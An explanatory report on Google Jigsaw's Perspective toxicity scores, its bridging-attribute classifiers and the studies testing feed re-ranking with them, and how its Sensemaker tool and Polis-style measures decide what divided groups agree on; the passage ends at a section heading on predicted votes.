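# Google Jigsaw's bridging classifiers and Sensemaker tools for finding agreement

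## What did Jigsaw want to change, and what does "bridging" mean?

Jigsaw is a unit of Google that builds free software for problems such as online abuse, censorship and political division. Since 2024 it has released two kinds of tool meant to help find what divided people can accept. The bridging attributes are scores that estimate how likely a comment is to contain qualities such as curiosity, compassion or reasoning, so that a website can show such comments first. Sensemaker is open-source software that uses language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to sort and summarize thousands of comments from the public and report where people agree. Both followed from Jigsaw's earlier work on the Perspective API, which scores comments for rudeness and abuse.

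Google set up Jigsaw in 2010 to work on threats to open societies, according to TIME's *The AI That Could Heal a Divided Internet*. Yasmin Green, its chief executive, helped start it and took over in 2022. In a podcast interview, TechStuff's *The Story* (2025), she described Jigsaw as an incubator that has no revenue of its own and tries to work on things that others neglect.

### The Perspective API

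An API lets one program send requests to another. A news site that uses the Perspective API sends the text of a reader's comment to Jigsaw and gets back a number between 0 and 1. Jigsaw released the service in February 2017 and tested it with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). Its main score is for toxicity. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Human raters labeled comments, and a machine-learning model learned to score new ones by how similar they were to those rated toxic. Other scores cover insults, profanity, threats, sexually explicit language and attacks on identity. The site decides how to use the scores, and can hide a comment automatically, send it to a moderator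 or move it down the page.

The service was free, and Jigsaw (2021) counted 500 million requests a day. Academic use also grew. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. In 50 of them, social scientists used it to measure the tone of online debate. Another 29 concern developers who used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data. In 61, researchers used it to test language models, mostly by scoring what the models wrote.

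Jigsaw says in documentation quoted in Hi-Network's *Google's Jigsaw subsidiary adds AI tools to build a nicer internet* (2024) that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that interpretation. They say Jigsaw normalized the scores against a collection of comments that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix that no real comment section resembles, so the scores match neither the severity of a comment nor the level of agreement among raters. A site can still use the scores to rank comments, but if it hides everything above 0.8, it has little idea how many of its readers would have objected.

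The toxicity scores also had biases. In Jigsaw's early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic only because they named an identity. A person familiar with the unit told Fortune (2017) that such phrases tended to appear alongside swear words and other offensive language in the training comments, so the model came to treat the identity term itself as a sign of abuse. Jigsaw published the failure and later ran a public competition to reduce it. Hartmann and colleagues call this rare among commercial providers. The service also disproportionately flags African-American English. After researchers reported racial bias in 2019, Jigsaw told Fortune (2019) that it was working on unintended bias "on an on-going basis".

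Other errors came from the model's reliance on surface wording. Vice's *Google's Anti-Bullying AI Mistakes Civility for Decency* describes a test in which "This is awesome" got a toxicity score of 3 percent, and adding an expletive before the last word raised it to 98 percent. Deeply harmful statements in polite language often passed as safe. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. This weakness is relevant to the bridging attributes too, because they also score a comment from its text alone.

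### From removing bad comments to raising good ones

Green described the change of direction in an October 2023 conversation with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. According to the transcript on archive.tw (2023), Green's team had been asking "what's the inverse to toxicity?" and was building classifiers (models that assign text to categories) for constructive speech. One was meant to distinguish questions asked to understand someone from questions asked to find material for a rebuttal.

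Jigsaw's argument starts from the limits of removing posts. Social media platforms tend to rank posts by engagement, meaning the clicks, likes and replies they get or are likely to get. Moderators and toxicity filters remove the worst posts, but engagement still determines the order of the rest, so an angry, one-sided post that breaks no rule isn't ranked any lower. Green told TIME that the result is an internet "that is driving us further and further apart".

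Several studies that Hartmann and colleagues cite support this step, and they also cast doubt on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. In one experiment, people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. Another team found that hostility toward the opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares and retweets on Facebook and Twitter. If toxic comments only drove readers away, as in Jigsaw's definition, engagement ranking would already push them down. They seem to repel some readers and engage others, and a ranking that counts clicks and replies promotes them because of the readers they engage.

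Three Jigsaw researchers, Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), give the fullest rationale in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness*. They observe that platforms remove more hateful content than ever, yet people are less satisfied with online speech, and many news sites have closed their comment sections. They also distrust the usual signals of quality, such as likes, which they call an "incomplete and crude representation of a user's ideals". A reader may like a cruel joke about the other party and still wish for a better debate. Surveys can measure such wishes directly, but platforms have little survey data, whereas they can compute a score from a comment's text without likes or surveys.

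Saltz and colleagues also hope that ranking good comments higher will "set better conversational norms", so that newcomers who see thoughtful comments at the top write thoughtfully too. This is the most ambitious part of their case and the hardest to test, because it concerns what people write after weeks or months on a site.

Advances in language models made the plan practical. TIME reported that developers had once needed millions of labeled examples to detect even simple forms of toxicity, but newer models could recognize complex qualities of language with far less preparation. On April 15, 2024, Jigsaw added seven experimental scores to the Perspective API: affinity, compassion, curiosity, nuance, personal story, reasoning and respect. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) reprints Jigsaw's definitions. For example, a comment shows nuance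 if it includes multiple points of view, and affinity if it refers to interests or outlooks that the writer shares with someone else.

### Two meanings of "bridging"

Jigsaw named these scores "bridging attributes". In the TechStuff interview, Green said they capture what helps people who disagree "stay in the conversation together". In this sense, a comment is bridging if it reads as constructive.

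"Bridging" also describes a comment that opposed groups approve of, whatever its style. Polis, an open-source platform, works with this idea. People post short statements on it and vote agree, disagree or pass on those of others. Tang told Green in the archive.tw transcript that the software groups participants by how they vote, then looks for statements that both sides support. Tang compared it to Community Notes, where X users write corrections to posts and the platform shows those that find support across camps. Saltz and colleagues use "bridging" for algorithms that promote content supported by users who have disagreed in the past, and say their own classifiers measure "prosocial" attributes.

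An invented case shows how far apart the two can be. A town is arguing over whether to close its main street to cars, and a shopkeeper writes:

> I have run a bakery on this street for nine years, and most of my customers come by car. I understand why families want cleaner air. Could someone who supports the closure explain where my customers would park?

The comment contains a personal story, a reason, a nod to the other side and a question. A text classifier would probably score it highly on several attributes. Supporters of the closure may vote against it all the same, because it is an argument for keeping the cars. Another resident writes:

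> The crossing by the school has been dark since March. Fix the damn lights.

The comment contains no story, curiosity or compassion, and its mild swearing might raise its toxicity score. Yet people on both sides of the argument about cars could readily agree with it.

A comment can also get many votes without broad support in both groups. Suppose that 800 residents oppose the closure and 200 support it. If 90 percent of the opponents and 10 percent of the supporters agree with the baker's comment, it gets 740 votes, 720 of them from opponents. If 70 percent of each group agree with the comment about the lights, it gets only 700 votes but has a majority in both groups.

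The text score is calculated without information about who will read a comment, and the vote measure ignores the comment's wording. Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap when they modeled which social media posts are resilient to toxic replies, since the resilient posts were not simply those low in toxicity. Tone and approval may still be connected, because fair wording can win over an opponent. Green remarked to Tang that systems like Community Notes give writers an incentive to use wording that appeals to different people. Only data on real comments and real votes can show how strong the connection is.

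A site can score a post's text as soon as someone submits it, but anyone, including a chatbot, can imitate a curious and compassionate tone. Votes take time and need a good turnout from each camp, but they are harder for one side to manipulate. Tang recalled that Airbnb had emailed its members in Taiwan and asked them to support the company in a Polis consultation. Tang argued that such a campaign can enlarge one camp but does not make that camp's statements more acceptable to the other. This argument assumes that the organizers cannot also plant voters in the opposing camp, so Tang's ministry checked participants' phone numbers or digital credentials in its own consultations.

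### Objections at the launch

One objection concerned who decides what makes a comment good. Vice had already raised it about toxicity, arguing that a company's definition of harmful speech matters when the company helps moderate so much of it. The question is harder for the bridging attributes because ranking comments by compassion or nuance favors a particular way of arguing, while a rule against abuse only sets a minimum. People with a serious grievance may see no reason to sound curious about the other side. Jigsaw's answer appears in the TechStuff interview, where Green says that Perspective supplies scores and publishers decide what kind of conversation they want. This is only a partial answer, because Jigsaw still defined what counts as reasoning, even if publishers choose how much weight to give it.

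Critics also worried about the political implications of altering online speech and about biases in language models that could marginalize certain voices, according to Best of AI's *The AI That Could Heal a Divided Internet* (2024), a summary of the TIME article. The concern about bias was reasonable given Perspective's record with identity terms and dialect. Jigsaw acknowledged that the tools were imperfect and that it had more work to do to rule out hidden biases. Hi-Network reported that Jigsaw also admitted in its documentation that the scores made no use of context, so a sincere question and a sarcastic one in the same words get the same score.

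Adoption was another problem, because the large platforms would have to accept a ranking that might reduce engagement. Jigsaw responded by offering the scores free to independent developers, hoping that smaller sites would show that users liked the new rankings. This could provide evidence, but it gave the large platforms no commercial reason to change.

### The turn to civic conversations and the end of Perspective

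Green had doubts about comment scoring even before the attributes came out. She told Tang in 2023 that it felt like "tweaking something that's not really working very well". She was more drawn to vTaiwan, a citizens' project that uses Polis and constrains the form of a discussion from the start. In 2024, when the bridging attributes came out, her team began to consider large conversations between policymakers and the people they represent. Sensemaker is part of that work. Jigsaw used it in 2025 in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where residents voted on one another's ideas through Polis, so the evidence of agreement came from votes rather than the tone of comments. Later that year, Jigsaw's *Building for Agency in the AI Era* announced a nationwide conversation for the 250th anniversary of the country's founding.

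Meanwhile, Jigsaw decided to close Perspective. The service, including its bridging attributes, runs until December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved and that there is "less demand for a standalone tool" of this kind. It offers users no direct help in moving to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the closure makes an old problem permanent. Jigsaw had retrained the model from time to time without version numbers or a public log of changes, so the same text could get different scores in different years. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of test sentences, with a later version of the service, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49 percent. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a well-known toxicity ranking. Researchers could at least detect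 such shifts by running the texts again, but after the shutdown they can no longer recover or verify a score.

As a partial remedy, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They also asked Jigsaw to publish its model versions and its instructions to raters, because outsiders need both to work out why Perspective over-flagged African-American English. They add that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw disclosed so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better. Replacing Perspective is not straightforward, because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw supplied and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

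## How do the bridging classifiers work, and does ranking by them help?

Jigsaw trained a separate classifier for each of the seven bridging attributes, and each classifier scores comments from 0 to 1. The table paraphrases the definitions in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives AUC-ROC, a measure of accuracy.

| Attribute | A comment has it if it... | AUC-ROC |
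|---|---|---|
| Affinity | refers to interests, motives or outlooks that the writer shares with someone else | 0.86 |
| Compassion | shows concern, empathy or support for other people's feelings | 0.91 |
| Curiosity | asks for clarification or follows up, to understand a person or idea better | 0.87 |
| Nuance | includes several points of view to give a full picture or add useful context | 0.88 |
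| Personal story | supports its statements with a personal experience | 0.95 |
| Reasoning | makes specific or well-argued points without disrespect or provocation | 0.87 |
| Respect | shows deference or appreciation, or acknowledges another person's validity | 0.96 |

### Training and accuracy

In November 2023, Jigsaw described its method in a model card, a short technical summary of a machine-learning model. The card, which Saltz and colleagues reprint, covers three early classifiers. Between 3 and 10 crowdsourced raters marked whether each comment contained a given attribute. The comment's label was the share who said it did, so if 6 out of 10 raters called a comment constructive, its label was 0.6.

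Jigsaw used thousands of these labeled comments to tune an encoder-only version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. An encoder converts text into numbers that represent its meaning, rather than writing replies as a chatbot does. The tuned model then converts those numbers into a score. According to the card, a score of 0.8 means a reader is 80 percent likely to see the quality in the comment. Hartmann and colleagues rejected the same interpretation of Perspective's toxicity scores.

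To test the models, Jigsaw held back some labeled comments and compared the scores with the labels. AUC-ROC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a comment that has the attribute, according to the raters, than to one that lacks it. Guessing would produce 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. The card lists 0.857 for constructiveness, 0.873 for curiosity and 0.957 for personal story, so the curiosity classifier puts about 87 out of 100 such pairs in the right order. AUC-ROC suits ranking because ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

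A high AUC-ROC doesn't show that a classifier measures the intended quality, because the classifier may respond to something that usually accompanies that quality. The nuance classifier reached 0.88, but Stray and colleagues removed it from their experiment because it mostly detected comment length, which they attribute to poor training data.

The three early classifiers also differ from the seven that Jigsaw released in April 2024. Constructiveness seems to have become reasoning, since the two definitions are almost identical. Personal story became narrower. In 2023 any experience of the writer or an acquaintance counted, but in the released version the story has to support what the comment says. Jigsaw also had early versions of compassion, nuance and respect, and one called similarity, which probably became affinity. Saltz and colleagues left these four out of their experiment because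 the other three were more accurate at the time.

Part of the training data came from a more careful labeling project. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes how a small team labeled 11,973 comments posted on news sites between 2015 and 2017. The raters trained together, helped refine the definitions and met weekly to discuss difficult cases. They agreed with each other more than isolated crowd workers had on an earlier dataset. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.63 for curiosity and from 0.22 to 0.44 for compassion. For reasoning it rose from 0.31 to 0.44, which still leaves a lot of disagreement.

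However, the raters had similar backgrounds. Of the seven who answered a survey, three were very liberal, three were slightly liberal and one preferred not to say. All seven lived in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area. One wrote, "Anything involving very far right politics was very difficult to remain unbiased." Discussion can help such a group agree, but it can't show whether conservatives would find the same comments respectful. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that the project needed more diverse viewpoints. They also note that the raters saw each comment without the surrounding ones, which makes sarcasm harder to recognize.

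### A test with news readers

Saltz and colleagues tested the three early classifiers on 460 news readers in the United States. Each person looked at comments on two New York Times articles, one about the best restaurants in New York and one an opinion piece about politics. One of four groups saw ten comments in the order used on the newspaper's site, and the other three saw the ten that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal story. The groups therefore saw different comments, not just a different order. Readers had a minute or two to scroll through each set on a mock phone screen before rating it.

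Ranking by curiosity or constructiveness improved most ratings of the political comments. The table shows average ratings on four- or five-point scales. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the ranking had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05.

| Political comments | Site's order | Curiosity | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
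| Hostile replies likely | 4.53 | 4.16 (p = .03) | 4.14 (p = .02) |
| Respect likely | 1.75 | 2.07 (p = .038) | 2.04 (p = .08) |
| Informative | 2.13 | 2.65 (p < .001) | 2.69 (p < .001) |
| Trustworthy | 1.89 | 2.33 (p = .001) | 2.35 (p < .001) |
| Interesting | 2.21 | 2.59 (p = .049) | 2.63 (p = .027) |

The evidence on respect is weaker than the paper's title implies. The text gives p = .38 for the effect of curiosity, but the statistical tables give .038, so the text probably contains a misprint. Saltz and colleagues also describe the overall effect of ranking on respect, across both articles, as significant, but their tables give p = .058. The results for interest are also close to the .05 threshold. The statistical test corrects for comparing several rankings on one measure, but not for testing eight measures, so one or two results near .05 could be due to chance. The results for trust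 and informativeness are much stronger.

Readers also rated the constructive comments as more favorable to Republican voters than the comments in the site's order (2.62 versus 2.24 out of 5, p = .033). The question was about the commenters' attitudes, so this doesn't show that the readers themselves felt warmer toward Republicans.

Personal stories made no significant difference to any rating of the political comments. Some readers said these stories contained "a lot of emotion" or "bias". In the restaurant article, personal stories (p = .018) and constructiveness (p = .004) made the comments more informative, but curiosity had no significant effect. People choosing a restaurant wanted recommendations, and other people's questions didn't provide them. A site that averages all the attributes may therefore promote comments that are useful on one topic but irrelevant on another.

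None of the rankings significantly changed how likely people were to look at the comments on a similar article in future. Length may be one reason, since the constructive comments were usually the longest and one reader found it "a little exhausting to read it all". Saltz and colleagues list other limits: they used only two articles with ten comments each, hid likes and replies, and did not consider readers' politics when recruiting. The experiment also measured only first impressions of a page.

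### Six months on real feeds

Stray and colleagues ran a much larger test around the 2024 presidential election. They recruited desktop users of Facebook, X or Reddit to install a browser extension that could change their feeds, and randomly assigned each user to the platform's normal ranking or one of five alternatives. The experiment lasted six months, and the analysis includes 9,386 users. Jigsaw paid part of the cost and some of its staff are co-authors, but the team registered its main outcomes and analysis methods in advance.

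Two of the alternatives used Jigsaw's scores. Both reordered roughly the first 50 posts or comments on a page without adding or removing any. "Uprank Bridging" ordered them by a simple average of six attributes, leaving out nuance:

> bridging score = (reasoning + personal story + affinity + compassion + respect + curiosity) ÷ 6

"Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" subtracted two penalties:

> final score = bridging score − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

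Here "persuasion" means manipulative rhetoric. Its score averages the fearmongering score, the stereotyping score, and the average of the scores for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation (treating people as inferior or as outsiders). The toxicity penalty averages the scores for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. Suppose an angry but well-argued post has a bridging score of 0.5, a persuasion score of 0.6 and a toxicity score of 0.2. Its final score is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.1. A milder post with a bridging score of 0.3 and no penalties would rank below it under the first formula and above it under the second.

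The other three methods changed which posts people saw:

- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed. A language model rated possible replacements for how far they contradicted political stereotypes, and for whether the user would agree with the source but not the post, or the reverse. The higher of the two ratings decided which posts came first.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. A post's score was the lower of its two party ratings. The team did not systematically check these predictions.
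- "Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to the user's interests, up to 15 percent of the feed. A quarter came from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones.

The main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. The researchers measured it by combining warmth ratings on a 100-point scale with questions about having friends from each party. The table gives effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the reported standard errors, show the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. An asterisk marks a change in active time that is significant at p < .05.

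| Ranking method | Effect on polarization (95% interval) | Facebook, min/day | X, min/day | Reddit, min/day | All three, min/day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | +0.06 |
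| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.30* |
| Add News | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

Raising bridging posts while lowering toxic ones significantly reduced polarization. Raising bridging posts alone did not, although its interval includes both no effect and a reduction larger than 0.042. The difference between the two methods is 0.027, too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. The results can't show which of the five methods is best, because all five intervals overlap, the methods started on different dates, and only the two Jigsaw methods reordered comments as well as posts.

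They also can't show whether Jigsaw's bridging attributes contributed to the significant result. Every group that had toxic posts ranked lower also had bridging posts ranked higher, so the toxicity penalties could have caused most of the effect. When Stray and colleagues combined the two groups that used Jigsaw's scores, the effect was −0.029 and just missed significance. Their planned main test, which combined all five methods, found a significant effect of −0.027.

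These effects are small. A change of 0.042 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 48th percentile. Across all five methods, the gap in warmth between the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points, from an average of around 40. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the change would reverse about two and a half years of growth. Other interventions against polarization have produced an average change of 5.4 points. However, most were single sessions whose effects may fade, while a platform can keep a ranking in place for all its users.

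The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would also apply on phones and give users a reason to post differently. This is plausible, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test it. The researchers found that the ranking had no significant effect on empathy for the other party, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news.

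Neither Jigsaw method significantly changed the total time users spent on the three platforms, which was about eight and a half minutes a day, or their total number of likes, shares and other actions. The method that lowered toxic posts as well as raising bridging ones reduced time on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. In the surveys, people in the two Jigsaw groups did not report significantly worse experiences on social media, unlike those in the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes groups. These results weaken the objection that platforms would lose users by adopting the scores, though Facebook would have less reason to try them than X.

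The paper's headline figures for active time may be unreliable. The figures for all five methods are almost identical to those for the two Jigsaw methods combined, although the Jigsaw sample is much smaller. One set may have been copied by mistake, so the results for individual methods are safer to rely on.

### Whose views reach the top?

A ranking can improve the tone of a page and still leave some groups without a comment they support. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined this risk in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, using a fairness test called justified representation. Suppose that *n* people vote and a site has room for *k* comments. The selection passes if, in every group of at least *n/k* people who all approve of the same comment, at least one member approves of a selected comment.

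In the town that is arguing over its main street, imagine that six residents vote and the site can show three comments. A group then needs two people to qualify. Their votes are as follows:

| Residents | Comments they approve of |
|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, who want the street closed | cleaner air |
| Carl and Dina, who want it open | customer parking |
| Eve, who wants it closed, and Finn, who wants it open | street lights, trash cans, benches |

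If the site ranks by cross-group approval, the comments about air and parking score zero because each has support on only one side. The comments about lights, trash cans and benches each have one supporter on each side, so they fill all three places. Ana and Ben agree on a comment and are a large enough group, but neither approves of anything on the page, so the selection fails the test. A selection of air, parking and lights would pass.

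Revel and colleagues applied the test to answers about campus protests from Remesh, a platform where people answer questions in their own words and vote on each other's answers. For each of ten questions, most with about 300 participants, they selected eight comments by each of three measures. The comments selected by the average of Jigsaw's seven bridging scores passed on all ten questions. Those selected by cross-group approval, the lowest approval rate among left-, center- and right-leaning participants, passed on five. Those selected by engagement, the total number of approvals, passed on three.

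When comments were selected by engagement, 18 percent of participants approved of none of them. The share was 15 percent for cross-group approval, and for the bridging scores it was 4 percent according to the text and 5 percent according to the detailed results. When the researchers required every selection to pass the test, the shares fell to 5 percent for engagement, 4 percent for cross-group approval and 2 percent for the bridging scores. For the bridging scores, this requirement lowered the total score by about a tenth, going by the results for individual questions.

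The bridging scores' success is surprising because the classifiers have no information about votes. Revel and colleagues prove that a score based only on text can conflict with fair representation to any degree. They suggest that the attributes may appeal to a wider range of groups than the three political camps. But they point out that each participant voted on only a few comments, and Remesh predicted the rest of the votes. If its predictions favor long comments, and long comments get high bridging scores, the result could be partly an artifact.

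The selected comments suggest that the bridging scores may reward length. For a question about limiting inappropriate protests, the engagement ranking included "More of a police presence", while the bridging scores favored answers several sentences long. The average bridging score also included nuance, an attribute that Stray and colleagues dropped because it mostly tracked length. Long answers may contain more points that somebody can agree with, but only real votes on all the comments could show whether that explains their high scores or the predictions are wrong.

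A page could also pass the test without any agreement between opponents, for example by including one partisan comment from each camp that the other camp couldn't accept. The Remesh result is evidence that ranking by bridging scores included many viewpoints in one dataset, but it doesn't show whether high-scoring comments win approval across political divides.

### Possible bias in the scores

These four papers report no direct test of whether the bridging scores are biased by dialect, politics or writing style. The older toxicity scores over-flagged African-American English, and the bridging classifiers could have a similar problem if raters found reasoning or respect harder to recognize in some dialects. Revel and colleagues cite evidence that civility classifiers also disproportionately flag comments about encounters with racism.

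There are some indirect signs of possible bias in the scores. The raters' politics are a reason to check for political bias, and length can affect a comment's score, as it does with the nuance classifier. Stray and colleagues left Perspective's profanity score out of their toxicity penalty because it flagged too many constructive comments, so rough language can be a poor guide to a comment's value. Revel and colleagues compared how well each selection represented left-, center- and right-leaning participants, but the result depends on which comments were available and doesn't show whether equally good comments from each side get equal scores.

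A direct test would compare the scores of paired comments that make the same point in different dialects, or of equally well-reasoned arguments from the left and the right. The result would also matter for Sensemaker, which uses similar scores to order quotes. Outside researchers can run this test on the original classifiers only until Perspective closes.

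## How does Sensemaker decide what people agree on?

Jigsaw has published two versions of Sensemaker, which find agreement in different ways. The first counts real votes on short statements, such as those people post on Polis. The later version works on longer survey answers that nobody has voted on, so a language model predicts how each participant would vote.

### The first version

Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* describes the first version. It works in five steps:

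1. A language model, by default Google's Gemini, reads the statements and lists the topics and subtopics. Organizers can supply their own list instead.
2. The model sorts the statements in batches. A statement can belong to several topics, so the topic percentages in a report add up to more than 100.
3. For each subtopic, the model describes up to five themes, using only the text of the statements.
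4. The software uses vote counts to pick the statements with the clearest agreement and those with the clearest disagreement. The model then summarizes each set.
5. The model combines the shorter summaries into an overview. Jigsaw calls this recursive summarization.

The fourth step produces the "common ground" section. The software uses only the number of agree, disagree and pass votes on each statement, not its wording. It leaves out statements with fewer than 20 votes, because two early votes in favor could otherwise look like broad support. The summary includes citations, so a reader can check the original statements and their votes.

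The overview is less closely tied to the votes because it draws on the themes, which come from the text alone, and doesn't refer to the common-ground section. An idea that many people submit and most voters reject could therefore appear in the overview as a major theme. An official who reads only the first page would learn what people wrote about, but not necessarily what they agreed on.

Sensemaker also labels the agreement in each subtopic as high, moderately high, moderately low or low. It calculates the share of the subtopic's statements that count as common ground and compares it with the shares in other subtopics. A subtopic with 5 such statements out of 20 would rank above one with 10 out of 100. Because the labels are relative, a subtopic labeled "high" in a bitter dispute may contain little agreement.

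Jigsaw reports that about 90 percent of statements went into the same topic or topics when it ran the software again. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a model can repeat a mistake. At that rate, about 100 statements in a conversation of 1,000 would change topics, which could alter the agreement labels of small subtopics. In April 2025, running the whole process on about 1,000 statements with Gemini 1.5 Pro cost less than $1.

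Jigsaw checked the summaries for invented content, both by hand and with automated raters, but its documentation gives no error rate. Jigsaw also evaluated the topics with the silhouette coefficient, which measures whether items resemble others in their own group more than those in the nearest other group, but the documentation gives no scores. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* says the company built and tested the software for English.

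### Overall agreement or agreement across groups?

"Common ground" could mean high support among all voters or support within each opposing group. The sample command in Jigsaw's documentation uses a setting called AGGREGATE_VOTE, which, as its name suggests, pools everyone's votes.

The developer nishio's notes on the code, *SensemakerにYouTubeの高評価だけ入れたらどうなる?*, cover what would happen if the only votes were YouTube likes. The AI model Claude wrote the walkthrough, so it is a weak source, but it quotes a message from the software that defines common ground as at least 20 votes and at least 70 percent agreement. For a difference of opinion, the agree and disagree rates must both be between 40 and 60 percent. With likes alone, nearly every comment with 20 likes would count as common ground, and the software would find almost no disagreement.

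Organizers can also supply separate vote counts for each group, but Jigsaw's instructions don't explain how the software then scores a statement. Common ground means overall agreement under the sample setting, and cross-group approval only if organizers score the groups separately. Readers can't tell which meaning applies unless the report specifies it.

The nonprofit behind Polis has a measure designed for cross-group approval. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that Polis first estimates the chance that a member of each group will agree with a statement:

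> estimated agreement = (agrees + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 give a group that has not voted an estimate of one half, and make estimates less extreme when they are based on only a few votes. Multiplying the estimates for all the groups gives the group-informed consensus. A statement's score can stay low if one small group opposes it, even if everyone else supports it.

Suppose that 80 residents of the town want to keep the main street open to cars and 20 want to close it. All 100 vote on two proposals:

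| Proposal | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Overall agreement | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add parking | 76 | 2 | 78% | 77/82 × 3/22 = 0.13 |
| Repair the street lights | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 = 0.47 |

Parking ranks first by overall agreement, although nine-tenths of the smaller group don't support it, and the lights rank first by group-informed consensus. Parking easily clears Sensemaker's 70 percent threshold, while the lights only just reach it. The code that nishio quotes also adds 1 to the count and 2 to the total when it estimates how many people passed. If it does this for agreement too, the lights score 71/102, or 69.6 percent, and just miss the common-ground section.

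### Which groups count?

The group-informed consensus score depends on the number of groups, so scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are not comparable. For example, 75 percent support in every group gives a score of about 0.56 with two groups but about 0.24 with five.

The product can also be higher for a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60 people approve of a statement, out of one group of 70 and another of 30. If 42 of them come from the large group and 18 from the small one, approval is 60 percent in both, and the product is 0.36. If 30 come from each group, approval is only 43 percent in the large group but 100 percent in the small one, and the product rises to 0.43. Remesh uses the lowest approval rate in any group, so the first case scores higher,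 at 0.60 compared with 0.43.

Their main objection is that both platforms rely on a single division into groups. Residents who disagree about cars may divide differently over taxes or schools, and a statement that drivers and cyclists both support may still divide old and young people. Polis finds its groups by placing people with similar votes close together on a map and dividing the map into clusters. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score "can vary significantly" with the groups chosen.

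Blair and colleagues propose using many divisions instead. Every statement splits the voters into those who approve of it and those who don't. Their method scores the street lights by measuring the lights' approval rate on each side of every split, combining the two rates, and averaging the results over all the statements. One version combines the rates by taking the lower one. Another, called pairwise disagreement, is equivalent to taking every pair of people who approve of the lights and adding up the share of statements on which they disagree. A pair that disagrees on 6 out of 10 statements adds 0.6, and a pair that always agrees adds nothing.

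The two new measures were tested on 2,836 people's votes in an experiment during the 2007 French presidential election. Each person could approve of any number of the 12 candidates. The centrist François Bayrou won approval from 47 percent, and his supporters were spread across the political spectrum. Both new measures ranked him first. The Polis measure ranked him 11th because of how the clustering had divided the voters.

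Missing votes make the problem worse. In a public collection of Polis conversations, the median conversation has only 15.5 percent of the votes it would have if every participant voted on every statement. When Blair and colleagues hid more than half of the election votes at random, the Polis ranking became noticeably less reliable. They then hid votes to mimic the gaps that would result from Polis's system for choosing which statements to show. With few votes left, the Polis ranking tended to run opposite to the one based on complete votes, while the new measures stayed stable.

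This is a strong warning about small or sparse conversations, but the test used election candidates rather than policy statements. The researchers also grouped voters only once, whereas Polis updates its groups as votes arrive. Their measures depend on the submitted statements reflecting the population's real disagreements, so a flood of off-topic comments would add irrelevant splits.

The choice of measure can change which comment ranks as the most bridging. Blair and colleagues compared the measures on a real Polis debate about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, the same debate that Jigsaw uses in its sample command. The top comment under the Polis measure, with 59 percent approval, warned that customers would have to pay more. Under pairwise disagreement, the top comment had 72 percent approval and called the policy a good but imperfect start on income inequality. Under the lower-rate version,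 it had 63 percent approval and argued that businesses should pay a living wage. A summary of "the most bridging comment" could therefore favor either side of the debate.

### From counted votes to predicted votes

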